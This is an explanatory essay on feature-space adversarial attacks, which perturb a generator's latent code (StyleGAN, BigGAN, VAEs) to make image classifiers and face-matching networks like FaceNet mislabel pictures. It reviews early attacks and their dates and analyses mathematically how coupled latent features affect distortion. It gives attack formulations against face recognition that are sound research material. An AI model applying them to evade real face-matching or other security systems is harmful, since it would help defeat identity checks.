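# Feature-space adversarial attacks on high-resolution images and the coupling of latent features

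## What is a feature-space attack?

A feature-space attack is a way of making an image classifier mislabel a picture. The attacker takes a generative model, a neural network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and adjusts the numbers until the classifier gets the label wrong while the picture still looks right to a person. Most attacks on classifiers alter the pixels directly and leave faint noise on the image. Changes made through the generative model tend instead to affect things like the light on a face or the scenery behind a bird.

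The technique is also called a latent-space attack or feature-based attack. Its early versions worked on small images. In *Generate High-Resolution Adversarial Samples by Identifying Effective Features*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) attributed this to the large number of features needed to express a large image and to the coupling of those features, which means roughly that the changes they make to the image overlap. They proposed learning which features to change. Whether their explanation is right depends partly on how the attack works and partly on what "large" means for a classifier that works on a shrunken copy of the image.

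### Pixel attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a photograph of a robin that a standard classifier labels correctly with 98.23 per cent confidence. Changing each pixel value by no more than 4/255 of its range, too little for a person to notice, makes the classifier mislabel it.

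The usual method for finding such a shift is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let x be the original image, y its correct label, and L the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier gives y less probability. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to bring L down. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to push L up, in small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

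The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to increase the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the magnitude, and α sets the step size. The projection Π maps the result back into an allowed set around the original image, usually the set of images in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small ε.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

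The limit ε keeps the attack hidden, which is the purpose people usually mention, but it also keeps the correct label the same. If no pixel has changed by more than a tiny amount, a picture of a robin is still a picture of a robin, and nobody needs to check. With a feature-space attack, we can't assume the label still applies without checking.

### Generators

A generator is a network g that turns a latent code z, a list of numbers, into an image g(z). Each number in the code is a latent feature. The code usually has far fewer numbers than the image. For example, BigGAN, which Chen and colleagues used for photographs of animals and objects, takes 128 numbers (plus a class label) and returns a 512×512 colour picture, which has 786,432 pixel values. Because the network is trained on real photographs, most codes give a plausible picture, and changing a code slightly gives a related one. However,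 any given number in the code may not correspond to something a person would name, such as hair colour.

Two kinds of generator matter for the early attacks. A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a range of likely codes and a decoder that rebuilds the image from one of those codes. It is trained to rebuild images accurately and to keep the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random draw from that distribution decodes to a plausible image. The images tend to be blurry.

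A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks, a generator and a discriminator. The discriminator learns to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. The resulting images are sharper, but a plain GAN has no encoder, so it can't directly map a photograph back to a code.

### The attack loop

Call the classifier or face-matching network under attack the victim model, f. In its generic form the attack runs like this.

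1. Obtain a starting code. The attacker can sample z at random, in which case the starting picture is synthetic, or can look for a code that reproduces a given real image x₀. The second option is inversion. With a VAE the encoder does it in one pass. With a GAN, Chen and colleagues start from a random z and follow the gradient of the pixel difference |g(z) − x₀| until it falls below a threshold.
2. Produce the image x = g(z).
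3. Feed x to the victim and compute a prediction loss, L_prd, which is low when the victim is wrong. For a classifier this can simply be the probability that f gives the correct class. If the attacker wants one particular wrong label (a targeted attack), it can be the negative logarithm of that label's probability.
4. Compute an image loss, L_img, which measures how far x has moved from the original x₀, or from the first synthetic picture if there was no original.
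5. Send the gradient back through both networks, first through f to the pixels and then through g to the code. The weights of both networks stay fixed.
6. Move z a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and go back to step 2. Stop when the victim errs or when the steps run out.

Added together, the two losses make the quantity that the attacker minimises:

L(z) = L_prd(f, g(z)) + λ · L_img(g(z), x₀)

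The number λ is an exchange rate. Set it high and the picture barely moves, so the victim goes on answering correctly. Set it low and the victim fails on a picture that may no longer resemble the original. Step 5 is the chain rule, and for the prediction loss it reads

∂L_prd/∂z = Jᵀ · ∂L_prd/∂x,

where J = ∂g/∂z, the generator's Jacobian, has one column for each latent feature and records how every pixel value responds to it. If g did nothing at all and the "code" were just the pixels, J would be the identity matrix and the loop would be an ordinary pixel attack with a soft penalty in place of the projection. All that is special about a feature-space attack comes in through g.

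Published attacks differ in which losses they use and how they combine them. Chen and colleagues alternate between the two losses instead of adding them. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) searches the codes of a GAN that takes a class label as a second input. Its loss penalises the code for moving away from its starting value and has no pixel term. In face matching, the victim model returns a distance D between two faces instead of a class. Chen and colleagues use max(0, 1.6 − D) as the prediction loss, so increasing D beyond 1.6 does not lower the loss further.

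Inversion is rarely exact, so the image g(z) usually differs slightly from the photograph before the attack begins. A distance measured from the photograph includes this error.

The loop as written needs the gradient ∂L_prd/∂x, which requires access to the victim's architecture and weights. An attack with this access is a white-box attack. In a query-only attack, the attacker sees only the victim's answers to submitted images. Mądry and colleagues describe this setting as "zero order" because it provides no gradient feedback. The attacker still has the generator and can compute J, so only ∂L_prd/∂x has to be estimated or taken from a substitute model. Guo and colleagues classify both approaches as black-box attacks.

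### Why pixel distance is a poor limit

Pixel distance does not reliably measure how different two images look. This is the problem with keeping PGD's simple rule and requiring g(z) to stay within ε of the original at every pixel. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of a slight rotation or shift, which changes a large share of the pixel values but which people hardly notice. Conversely, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, found pairs of images that were close in pixel distance but that participants often took for different objects or digits.

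*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) has the most careful measurement of when people notice a change to a photograph. A pixel p-norm is calculated by raising the size of each pixel change to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root. The norm with p = 2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and PGD's ε limits the norm with infinite p. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change one notch at a time and stopped when they first noticed a difference. Of 68 recruits, 42 passed the attention checks.

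One comparison shows that no p-norm matches how easily people notice a change to an image. The experimenters altered the red value of 288 pixels in a picture of a cat, either scattered at random or placed around the eyes. At equal strength the two changes have the same p-norm for every p, so if people judged by any p-norm they would notice both at the same strength. But the median participant noticed the scattered changes when the strength reached notch 62, and the changes around the eyes at notch 37.

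In a second comparison, more relevant to feature-space attacks, people noticed PGD's noise on a picture of a macaw at a median 2-norm of about 1,049. They noticed a reduction in contrast, which moved every pixel value towards the middle of the range, only at about 4,402. A smooth change across the image can therefore be about four times as large as noise before people notice it. None of the changes in the study came from a generator, so this is an argument by analogy, but many of the changes generators make are to light and tone. A strict pixel limit would rule out many changes that people wouldn't notice.

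### Unrestricted examples and human labels

Song and colleagues dropped the limit. Let o(x) be the label that people give to an image x, defined only for images that look legitimate to them. An unrestricted adversarial example is any such image with o(x) ≠ f(x). It need not be based on an original image. Every pixel-limited adversarial example also meets this definition.

The drawback is that someone has to determine o(x). Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote. The workers could also answer that the image was not a legitimate picture of anything on the list. On ordinary handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, the vote matched the known label 99.6 per cent of the time.

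*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set a stricter rule for a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. An attack counted only if all the human judges agreed on what the image showed. The contest used these two classes because people can tell them apart reliably. With finer categories, it would be harder to separate the judges' own disagreements from the attacker's success.

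The labelling affects the attack's measured success rate. In one experiment, Song and colleagues made 1,000 images for each digit, all constructed so that the victim classifier would get them wrong. Counting only the classifier's mistakes would have given the attack a score of 100 per cent. For one of the two victims, the workers accepted 96.8 per cent of the images meant as an 8, but only 48.3 per cent of those meant as a 1. The generator had failed to produce a recognisable 1 in the remaining images, so misclassifying them was hardly an error by the classifier.

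### Measures

The success rate is the percentage of attacked images that the victim model gets wrong. In a targeted attack, only the wrong label chosen by the attacker counts. For face matching, success usually means the victim no longer matches the altered face with the original. When the images are unrestricted, the count should include only those that people give the intended label.

The success rate also depends on how independent the victim model is of the attack. Shukla and Banerjee (2023), in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, report 92.86 per cent for targeted attacks on MNIST digits. But their victim is the discriminator of their own GAN, which is trained to give generated images the attacker's chosen label, so the figure is not comparable with one for a classifier that somebody else trained beforehand.

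Root mean square deviation (RMSD) measures the typical change per pixel. Chen and colleagues compute it as ‖x − x₀‖₂ / n for an n×n image with pixel values from 0 to 255. A colour image has 3n² values, so their result is √3 times the usual RMSD, which averages over all of them. Sen and colleagues used 299×299 pictures, and dividing their medians for the macaw picture by 299 gives comparable figures: people noticed the noise at about 3.5 and the loss of contrast at about 14.7. An RMSD of 10 could therefore be obvious or unnoticeable, depending on the kind of change.

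Structural similarity (SSIM) compares two images in small windows by their brightness, contrast and pattern. For windows a and b with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, it is

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + c₁)(2σ_ab + c₂) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + c₁)(σ_a² + σ_b² + c₂)),

averaged over the image, where c₁ and c₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. SSIM is more forgiving of an even change in brightness than RMSD is, but Sen and colleagues tested it as well and it did not fit what their participants noticed. Neither did distance inside a deep network's own representation. The closest fit they found, still a poor one, was the pixel 3-norm. A high SSIM is some evidence that a change is mild and no proof that people would miss it.

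### Two meanings of resolution

"High-resolution" in this literature describes the images the generator produces. Chen and colleagues attacked with StyleGAN, a face generator that produces 1024×1024-pixel images, and with BigGAN at 512×512. The victim model typically works on much smaller images.

One of the models they attacked was FaceNet, which turns a face into 128 numbers and matches two faces when the squared distance between their numbers is below a threshold, 1.242 on a standard test set. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) crop each photograph tightly around the face and resize it to the network's input size, which ranges from 96×96 to 224×224 across versions. Much higher resolution seems unnecessary. At a fixed rate of false matches, a version built for 220×220 inputs accepted 86.4 per cent of same-person pairs when the pictures had 65,536 pixels (256×256) and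 84.5 per cent at 120×120. Accuracy collapsed only at around 40×40.

Another target was ResNet-152, a 152-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), He, Zhang and colleagues trained it on 224×224 crops of resized photographs. The network accepts other input sizes, and at test time they also averaged its scores over several sizes, with the shorter side as long as 640 pixels. A larger input lowers the error slightly. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) lists an error of 23.0 per cent for this network on 224×224 test crops and 21.3 per cent on 320×320 crops.

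Shrinking a 1024×1024 picture to 224×224 leaves one pixel for about every 21 in the original, though a tight crop around the face lowers that ratio somewhat. Finer detail hardly reaches the victim model, but it still counts in a pixel distance measured at full size. FaceNet may receive exactly as many pixels from a 1024×1024 face as from a 256×256 one. If the larger picture is harder to attack, most of the added difficulty has to come from the generator and the image loss, because the victim model's task has barely changed.

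## Why were the first feature-space attacks made on small images?

The feature-space attacks of 2017 and 2018 used images of digits, house numbers and faces, none larger than 64×64 pixels. FaceNet's smallest input, at 96×96, has more than twice as many pixels. Chen and colleagues attributed the use of small images to the number and coupling of the features in a large one. A more mundane explanation is that an attack can't produce a larger image than its generator can, and for a while few generators produced large images well. The two explanations imply different dates for the first attacks on large images, so the actual dates can help to decide between them.

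### The early attacks

Creswell, Bharath and Sengupta (2017), in *LatentPoison*, trained a VAE with a 200-number code on 64×64 photographs from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity faces. They then looked for a single shift Δz that would work on almost any face. Adding it to the code should carry the face from one class to the other, smiling or not smiling, and subtracting it should carry the face back. They found the shift by minimising

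J(Δz) = BCE(1 − y, ỹ) + ‖Δz‖ₚ

Here y is the true label (1 for a smile, 0 for none) and ỹ is a classifier's score for the decoded face. BCE, the binary cross-entropy, is small when ỹ is close to the opposite label, 1 − y. The last term keeps the shift small. A second classifier then scored the results. With p = 2 and a VAE trained beforehand, it gave the faces that had gained a smile a confidence of 0.98, compared with 0.80 for photographs of real smiles.

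Chen and colleagues list this as one of two feature-space attacks limited to low resolution, but it doesn't fool a classifier. The attack adds or removes a smile, and the classifier correctly reports the new expression. The person deceived is whoever receives the decoded image without knowing that someone tampered with the code in transit.

*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (2017), by Zhao, Dua and Singh, is closer to the attack loop. As Song and colleagues describe it, the method uses GANs to map an image to a code, then searches nearby codes for images that the victim model misclassifies.

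Song and colleagues themselves started from random codes. Their generator was an AC-GAN, which adds a third network to the usual two. This auxiliary classifier, c, learns to name the class of a picture, and the generator has to satisfy it as well as the discriminator. The generator therefore learns to draw whatever class the attacker asks for. To attack, they chose a class yₛ to draw, a wrong label yₜ for the victim f to give, and a random starting code z⁰. They then adjusted z to minimise L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂, where

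- L₀ = −log f(yₜ | g(z, yₛ))
- L₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)
- L₂ = −log c(yₛ | g(z, yₛ))

L₀ falls as the victim f gives more probability to the wrong label. L₁ penalizes each of the m latent features only for movement beyond ε. Without this term, the search might arrive at the same picture for a class every time. L₂ falls as the auxiliary classifier c gives more probability to yₛ, so c is used during the search in place of a human judge of whether the picture still shows yₛ. This helps only if c and f make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues assumed but did not test.

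They ran the attack on 28×28 MNIST digits, 32×32 house numbers from the Street View collection SVHN, and 64×64 CelebA faces, which the target classifier sorted into male and female. The best-known results concern two MNIST classifiers with certified defences, which come with a proof that, for a given image, no pixel change below some limit can alter the classifier's answer. For changes of up to 0.1 of the pixel range, the proofs capped the success rate of any pixel attack at 35.0 per cent for one classifier and 5.8 per cent for the other. The feature-space attack succeeded on 86.6 and 88.8 per cent of the pictures that passed the five-worker vote. These results don't contradict the proofs, which cover only pixel changes below the limit.

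A pixel attack can reach similar success rates if the attacker accepts more visible changes. Song and colleagues raised PGD's limit on pixel changes to 0.31 for the first classifier and 0.2 for the second, and it succeeded 86.0 and 83.5 per cent of the time. They then showed people an attacked digit beside a real one. People picked out PGD's digits 92.9 and 87.6 per cent of the time and the AC-GAN's 76.8 and 78.2 per cent. The generated digits were therefore less conspicuous, but people still spotted them well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

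The targeted version of the attack succeeded on 85.2 per cent of MNIST digits, 84.2 per cent of house numbers and 91.1 per cent of faces against classifiers with adversarial training, which is training on attacked images with their correct labels. The faces were the largest images and had the highest success rate, but this is weak evidence about the effect of size because the face classifier had only two classes and the others had ten.

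Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, dropped the search over codes. They trained a GAN that takes a class label, copied its generator, and kept training the copy until its images fooled the victim classifier. Their loss has one term for the classifier's output and another for the pixel distance between the images that the two generators produce from the same code. After training, any random code yields an attack image immediately. Making 1,000 digits took 0.2 seconds, against at least two and a half minutes for the search by Song and colleagues. On face classifiers with adversarial training, success rates ranged from 95.8 to 99.6 per cent, but Wang and colleagues describe no human vote to support these rates, and they show some unrealistic images among the results.

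Their images of digits and clothes were 28×28. They don't give the size of the faces, which was probably 64×64, because they took the generator's design from the same 2017 paper as Song and colleagues did. Coupling between latent features is unlikely to be why they kept the images small. The attack changes the generator's weights and accepts any latent code, so it doesn't involve choosing which latent features to change.

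### Coupled features or missing generators

Chen and colleagues explained in January 2020 that trying to fool the victim model and preserve the image by changing latent features directly can distort the image too much, and that the problem gets worse as the number of features grows. For example, about 20 features are enough for a 28×28 digit in a VAE, whereas StyleGAN uses 9,216 (18 × 512) for a 1024×1024 face. The attacker can't pick a few good features by hand, because the features are usually coupled. They added that pixel attacks work the same way at any resolution.

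They didn't test this by running the same attack at two image sizes. Both of their generators produce large images, and they designed their method, which learns a weight for each feature, to work around the problem they describe. The number of features also depends less on image size than their example suggests. *LatentPoison* used 200 features for a 64×64 face, while BigGAN uses 128, plus a class label, for a 512×512 image.

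The rival explanation depends only on the release dates of three image generators. Progressive GAN, by Tero Karras and colleagues, came out in October 2017 and generated faces at 1024×1024. BigGAN followed in September 2018 and generated 512×512 images of many kinds of objects. StyleGAN, also by Karras and colleagues, came out in December 2018 and generated 1024×1024 faces with better control over their features.

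If coupling was the obstacle, StyleGAN alone should not have helped much. Attackers could have searched its latent codes, but the images would have been badly distorted until someone found a way to choose among the features. If attackers had only lacked generators for large images, attacks on such images should have followed soon after StyleGAN, using ordinary gradient steps.

### The calendar

| Date | Generator or attack | Image size |
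|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | Progressive GAN (generator) | 1024×1024 |
| November 2017 | Creswell and colleagues | 64×64 |
| 2018 | Song and colleagues | 28×28 to 64×64 |
| September 2018 | BigGAN (generator) | 512×512 |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN (generator) | 1024×1024 |
| April 2019 | Wang and colleagues | 28×28; faces probably 64×64 |
| July 2019 | Type I attack on StyleGAN codes | 1024×1024 |
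| November 2019 | First ordinary attack on StyleGAN codes in this list | 1024×1024 |
| January 2020 | Chen and colleagues | 512×512 and 1024×1024 |

The July 2019 entry comes from the laboratory that later proposed the coupling explanation. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attack Type I*, turned the usual attack around. Normally the attacker makes a change that people consider unimportant, and the victim changes its answer. They call this a Type II attack. In a Type I attack the picture really becomes something else and the victim doesn't notice. With f for the victim and o for the human label, as before, the two are

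- Type II: f(x′) ≠ f(x) and o(x′) = o(x)
- Type I: f(x′) = f(x) and o(x′) ≠ o(x)

The names come from statistics, where a Type I error is a false positive. In one of their examples, a handwritten 4 gradually turns into a 5, but the classifier still labels it a 4 with 99.41 per cent confidence. *LatentPoison* fits neither definition, because the label a human would give and the classifier's output change together.

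For faces, Tang and colleagues first used a VAE they had trained on 64×64 pictures. They changed the person's apparent sex while FaceNet still matched the face to the original. Thirty annotators judged the results, and the average success rate was 69.8 per cent over 1,000 faces.

The version of July 2019 adds an attack on the 512-number input code of StyleGAN. Its loss is

L(z′) = k · J₁(g(z′)) + max(ε − ‖z′ − z‖², 0)

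where J₁ is FaceNet's distance between the new face and the old one. The first term keeps FaceNet convinced that it's the same person, and the second pushes the code away from its starting point. There are no weights for individual features. In the six examples they print, the 1024×1024 face changes a great deal, yet the FaceNet distance stays between 0.63 and 1.05, below the matching threshold of 1.242. They give no success rate for this experiment, and they could no longer choose the direction of the change, such as from male to female.

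The same researchers went from 64×64 to 1024×1024 images when they changed generator. They credit the larger size to "the great generative ability of StyleGAN" and add that the choice of generator affects how the pictures look but not how well the attack works. Xiaolin Huang co-wrote both this paper and the one that blamed coupled features six months later.

Chen and colleagues knew of this work but did not count it, on the grounds that their own was a Type II attack, in which the altered pictures look similar to the originals. Coupling, where changing one feature also changes other parts of the face, isn't a problem for a Type I attack, because the picture is supposed to change. The July 2019 result shows that gradients can guide a search through StyleGAN's codes, but not that the search would have left a face looking the same.

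A stronger counterexample, which Chen and colleagues don't cite, came four months later. In the first version of *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, dated 20 November 2019, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues made Type II attacks on 1024×1024 faces by taking gradient steps on StyleGAN's internal features. On average, six or seven steps were enough to make a classifier mistake a man for a woman or the reverse. The attack also worked on real photographs, after a search for StyleGAN features that reproduced them. It used no learned weights and no pixel penalty.

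Poursaeed and colleagues had workers label 4,800 of their attack images of rooms, buildings, cars and cats, but not their images of faces. The majority vote matched the intended label 99.2 per cent of the time. They also say that the attack images were far from the originals in pixel distance, so an attacker who cares about that distance might still want a better way to choose features. Chen and colleagues wrote that they were the first to conduct a high-resolution attack, but Poursaeed and colleagues' work came two months earlier.

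The calendar therefore favours the generators. Two groups reached 1024×1024 within a year of StyleGAN, and neither had to learn which features to change.

### Labels, judges and defences

Progressive GAN, which appeared in October 2017, could generate 1024×1024 faces, but none of the attacks in the table used it. They stayed at 64×64 or below for nearly two years after it appeared, so something besides image size must have deterred attackers.

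The first feature-space attacks were probably made on small images partly because they needed class labels. Song and colleagues needed a generator that could produce images of a chosen class, because otherwise they would not know which of the victim classifier's predictions were wrong. Progressive GAN's face model does not let the user choose a class. To work at 1024×1024, they would have had to train a large class-conditional generator. They instead adapted existing designs, the largest of which generated 64×64 images.

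Chen and colleagues raise a related objection to the auxiliary classifier. It has to do the same task as the victim, so every new task needs a new AC-GAN, and the method can't handle a task such as face matching, which has no fixed list of classes. The objection applies only partly to the attack itself, because Song and colleagues set λ₂ to 0 for every MNIST experiment, including those on both certified defences. The auxiliary classifier therefore played no part in those searches, although it had helped to train the generator. For house numbers and faces, they set λ₂ to 100. A pretrained generator removes much of the work of adapting to a new task. BigGAN already accepts a class label, and for face matching the original photograph provides the right answer.

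The need for human judges was another reason to use simple pictures. Song and colleagues say they chose digits and male or female faces because workers find these easier to label than the pictures in Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10. That choice had nothing to do with resolution, since CIFAR-10 pictures are 32×32, the same size as the house-number pictures.

The available defences also favoured small images. Researchers usually test a new attack on a classifier that resists older ones, and in 2018 the strongest guarantees of resistance existed only for small images. Song and colleagues used MNIST for their main result because the inventors of both certified defences could supply trained classifiers for it, and they note that such defences did not yet scale to larger datasets. According to Poursaeed and colleagues, the first certified defence for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in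 1,000 classes, came in 2019. They attacked it with images made against a different, undefended network, and its accuracy fell from 63.1 per cent to 37.8 or 21.7 per cent, depending on which of StyleGAN's features they had changed.

### Do small changes to the code ruin the picture?

The attacker also has little room to search if a small step in the code can change the generator's picture a lot or make it stop looking real. Tang and colleagues added a discriminator to their VAE attack to keep the code among those that real images produce, because the networks that guide the search become unreliable on other codes. Wang and colleagues point out that an auxiliary classifier's agreement doesn't guarantee a realistic picture, since networks sometimes give confident labels to images that mean nothing to a person. Poursaeed and colleagues object that nobody can interpret the latent features in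 the AC-GAN search, so the attacker can't control what changes in the picture.

The evidence on small steps is thin. Workers rejected about half of the attacked 1s, even though the loss penalized moving the code more than 0.1 per feature from its starting value. But Song and colleagues report no vote on the pictures before the attack, so the generator may have been bad at drawing 1s. The step sizes in their settings also do not consistently shrink as the pictures get larger. The movement allowed without penalty, ε, is 0.1 for the 28×28 digits and 0.01 for the 32×32 house numbers. For the 64×64 faces, it is 0.001 in attacks meant to get faces classified as male, but 0.1 in attacks from male to female.

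Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect the generator to be more robust than the classifier. A generator turns a few numbers into many, while a classifier does the reverse. In a rough linear model, the generator's average output changes less than the classifier's when their inputs change slightly. So if the classifier's label differs from the one the attacker gave the generator, the classifier is more likely to be wrong. The proof assumes that the entries of each network's Jacobian are independent, which can't be quite right for a generator because neighbouring pixels tend to change together.

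Their second calculation concerns the number of features. If the victim's score is roughly linear in the code, s ≈ wᵀz + b, an attacker who moves every latent feature by ε in the helpful direction changes the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. If the weights stay about the same size, this change grows with the length of the code, so a longer code gives the attacker more power. The calculation leaves out the effect on the picture, which Chen and colleagues see as the difficulty. Both could be right if a longer code makes the victim easier to fool but the damage to the picture harder to control.

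### Did StyleGAN reduce the coupling?

A weakness in the case for generators is that StyleGAN may have changed two things at once. It produced larger images than the generators in the early attacks, and it separated its features better. Poursaeed and colleagues chose it partly because it keeps broad attributes, such as the pose of a face, apart from fine random detail. Plain gradient steps may have worked on StyleGAN because its features are less coupled than those of earlier generators. If so, coupling was a real obstacle, and a better generator removed it before anybody learned to weight the features.

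The Shanghai group's own descriptions differ on this point. Chen and colleagues wrote in January 2020 that features are coupled in most cases, and attacked the 18 × 512 numbers that control StyleGAN's layers. Two months later, in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020) chose the same layer of StyleGAN because it is "disentangled". All four of them had also co-written the first paper. They moved the code far from its starting point while keeping the picture much the same. The average FaceNet distance between the two faces was 0.332, low enough for an easy match. Many changes to this code evidently have little effect on the face.

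It would help to distinguish between the two explanations if someone used plain gradient steps to attack a large image through a generator with badly entangled features. BigGAN might have been suitable for this test, but Chen and colleagues report only the version of the attack with learned weights. None of these papers measures how much any generator's features overlap.

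## How does coupling between features hurt an attack?

Chen and colleagues repeatedly call features "coupled" but never define the word. Researchers who study generators more often say "entangled", and they mean at least three things by it. The image changes that two features produce may overlap, one feature may alter several visible attributes, or the effect of one feature may depend on the value of another. A generator can have any of these properties without the others, and not all of them make an attack distort the image more.

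### Overlap, mixing and interaction

Two features overlap when they change the image in similar ways. Raising feature i by one unit changes the image by roughly jᵢ, the i-th column of the generator's Jacobian. To measure the overlap of two features, multiply jᵢ and jⱼ pixel by pixel and add up the products. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, trained generators to keep this number small for every pair of features, by adding a penalty to the training loss:

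Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (jᵢ · jⱼ)²

Features with zero overlap can still change the same pixels. Suppose one feature brightens a whole face evenly, and another brightens the left half and darkens the right half by the same amount. Both features change every pixel, but the products of their changes on the left cancel those on the right, so the overlap is zero.

Mixing means that one feature alters several attributes a person would name separately, such as hair and expression. *StyleFusion* (Kafri, Patashnik et al., 2021) notes that it is hard to change a person's hairstyle through the latent code without altering other parts of the face. Mixed features don't necessarily overlap. Suppose one feature changes only the smile, with image change s, and another changes only the hair, with image change h, where s and h have the same size and don't overlap. If we replace the two features with their sum and their difference,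 each new feature changes both smile and hair, but their overlap is (s + h)·(s − h) = ‖s‖² − ‖h‖² = 0.

Interaction means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Peebles, Peebles and colleagues (2020), in *The Hessian Penalty*, express its absence as a condition on second derivatives. For each output value G of the generator,

∂²G / ∂zᵢ∂zⱼ = 0 whenever i ≠ j.

A Progressive GAN with a 12-number code was trained on 50,000 photographs and 50,000 line drawings of shoes. Changing one feature, z₆, could turn a drawing into a photograph, but the value needed varied with the other eleven numbers, and for some codes no value worked. After further training with a penalty on the second derivatives, the switch consistently happened at z₆ = 0.

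Penalising interaction doesn't necessarily remove overlap. If the image were a linear function of the code, all the second derivatives would be zero, but two features could still change the image in nearly the same way. Wei and colleagues compared the two penalties on computer-drawn scenes in which an object varied in colour, shape, and horizontal and vertical position. With the interaction penalty, two features moved the object horizontally. With the overlap penalty, each property had its own feature, except colour, which had two for different colours.

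Of the three meanings, overlap best explains why Chen and colleagues say an attacker can't judge features one at a time. Its effect on distortion is also the easiest to calculate.

### The cheapest small change

Suppose the attacker changes the code by a small amount Δz. The picture then changes by approximately JΔz, and the squared pixel distance is

‖JΔz‖² = Δzᵀ JᵀJ Δz = Δzᵀ M Δz, with M = JᵀJ.

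M is the image-cost matrix, with one row and one column per latent feature. The diagonal entry Mᵢᵢ = jᵢ·jᵢ is the squared distance the image moves when feature i alone changes by one unit. The off-diagonal entry Mᵢⱼ = jᵢ·jⱼ is the overlap between features i and j.

The attacker also needs to know how the victim responds. Let f be a score that the attacker wants to raise, such as the victim's loss. By the same chain rule as in the attack loop, the small change raises f by a·Δz, where a = Jᵀ∇f. Each entry of a is the gain in f from a one-unit increase in one feature.

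The best small change reaches a fixed gain, say 1, at the lowest distortion. To find it, minimise ΔzᵀMΔz subject to a·Δz = 1. With a Lagrange multiplier μ, the solution satisfies MΔz = μa, which gives

Δz = M⁻¹a / (aᵀM⁻¹a),

with a squared pixel distance of 1/(aᵀM⁻¹a). The cheapest change is therefore proportional to M⁻¹a, whereas a plain gradient step is proportional to a. The two directions coincide when M is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means that all features move the image equally far and none overlap.

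If changing some combination of features leaves the image unchanged, M has no inverse, and the attacker has to add a small constant to its diagonal before using the formula. M is also large, with about 85 million entries for the 9,216-number StyleGAN code. It changes as the code changes, so the attacker would have to recompute or approximate it during the attack.

### Two worked examples

In each example the attacker needs a gain of 1 and has two features. The distances below are square roots of ΔzᵀMΔz.

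First let M = diag(1, 100) and a = (1, 1). The features don't overlap and the victim responds equally to both, but a unit of feature 2 moves the image ten times as far as a unit of feature 1. A plain gradient step changes both features equally, giving (0.5, 0.5) and a distance of √(0.25 + 25) = 5.02. The best step is about (0.990, 0.010), with a distance of 0.995. Dropping feature 2 altogether gives (1, 0) and a distance of 1.00, which is almost as small as the best step's and about a fifth of the gradient step's.

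Now let M have 1s on the diagonal and 0.9 off it, and let a = (1, 0). The two features move the image equally far and their effects overlap heavily, but the victim responds only to feature 1. The plain gradient step is (1, 0), which leaves feature 2 unchanged and moves the image a distance of 1. The best step is (1, −0.9). Its gain is still 1, but its squared distance is 1 − 2(0.9)(0.9) + 0.81 = 0.19, so its distance is about 0.44.

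Changing a feature that has no effect on the victim model can still help an attack by cancelling distortion from another feature. Suppose feature 2 only brightens the face, while feature 1 brightens it almost as much and also raises the eyebrows slightly. Only the eyebrows affect the victim's output. If the attacker increases feature 1 and lowers feature 2, the brightening cancels and the eyebrows stay raised. Leaving out feature 2 because it doesn't affect the victim's output more than doubles the distortion.

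### Weights can't correct for overlap

Chen and colleagues propose learning a weight for each feature. Weights can solve the first problem, because if M is diagonal, dividing each entry of the gradient by Mᵢᵢ gives M⁻¹a exactly. No choice of weights helps in the second example, because the gradient for feature 2 is zero and stays zero when multiplied by any weight.

The difficulty remains when the gradient for feature 2 is small but not zero. With a = (1, 0.1) and the same M, the best step is proportional to (0.91, −0.8), so feature 2 has to move against its own gradient. A positive weight can scale a change but can't reverse it. A negative weight could, but then ranking features by weight, as Chen and colleagues do to pick out the effective ones, would no longer make sense.

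A modest overlap between two features makes little difference. In the second example, replacing 0.9 with a general overlap c makes the best distance √(1 − c²). At c = 0.5 this is 0.87, so an attacker who ignores the overlap accepts only 15 per cent more distortion than necessary. But many small overlaps can add up. If feature 1 has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 75 features that don't overlap one another, the best distance is √(1 − 75 × 0.01) = 0.5. Ignoring all 75 features then doubles the distortion, though ignoring any one of them would barely change it. This is the most favourable reading of the claim that having many coupled features causes the trouble.

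Overlap can also increase or decrease the distance of the best attack. With a = (1, 1), raising the overlap from 0 to 0.9 increases the best distance from 0.71 to 0.97, because the two features make similar changes that add up. With a = (1, −1), the same rise in overlap reduces the best distance from 0.71 to 0.22, because the shared part of the change cancels.

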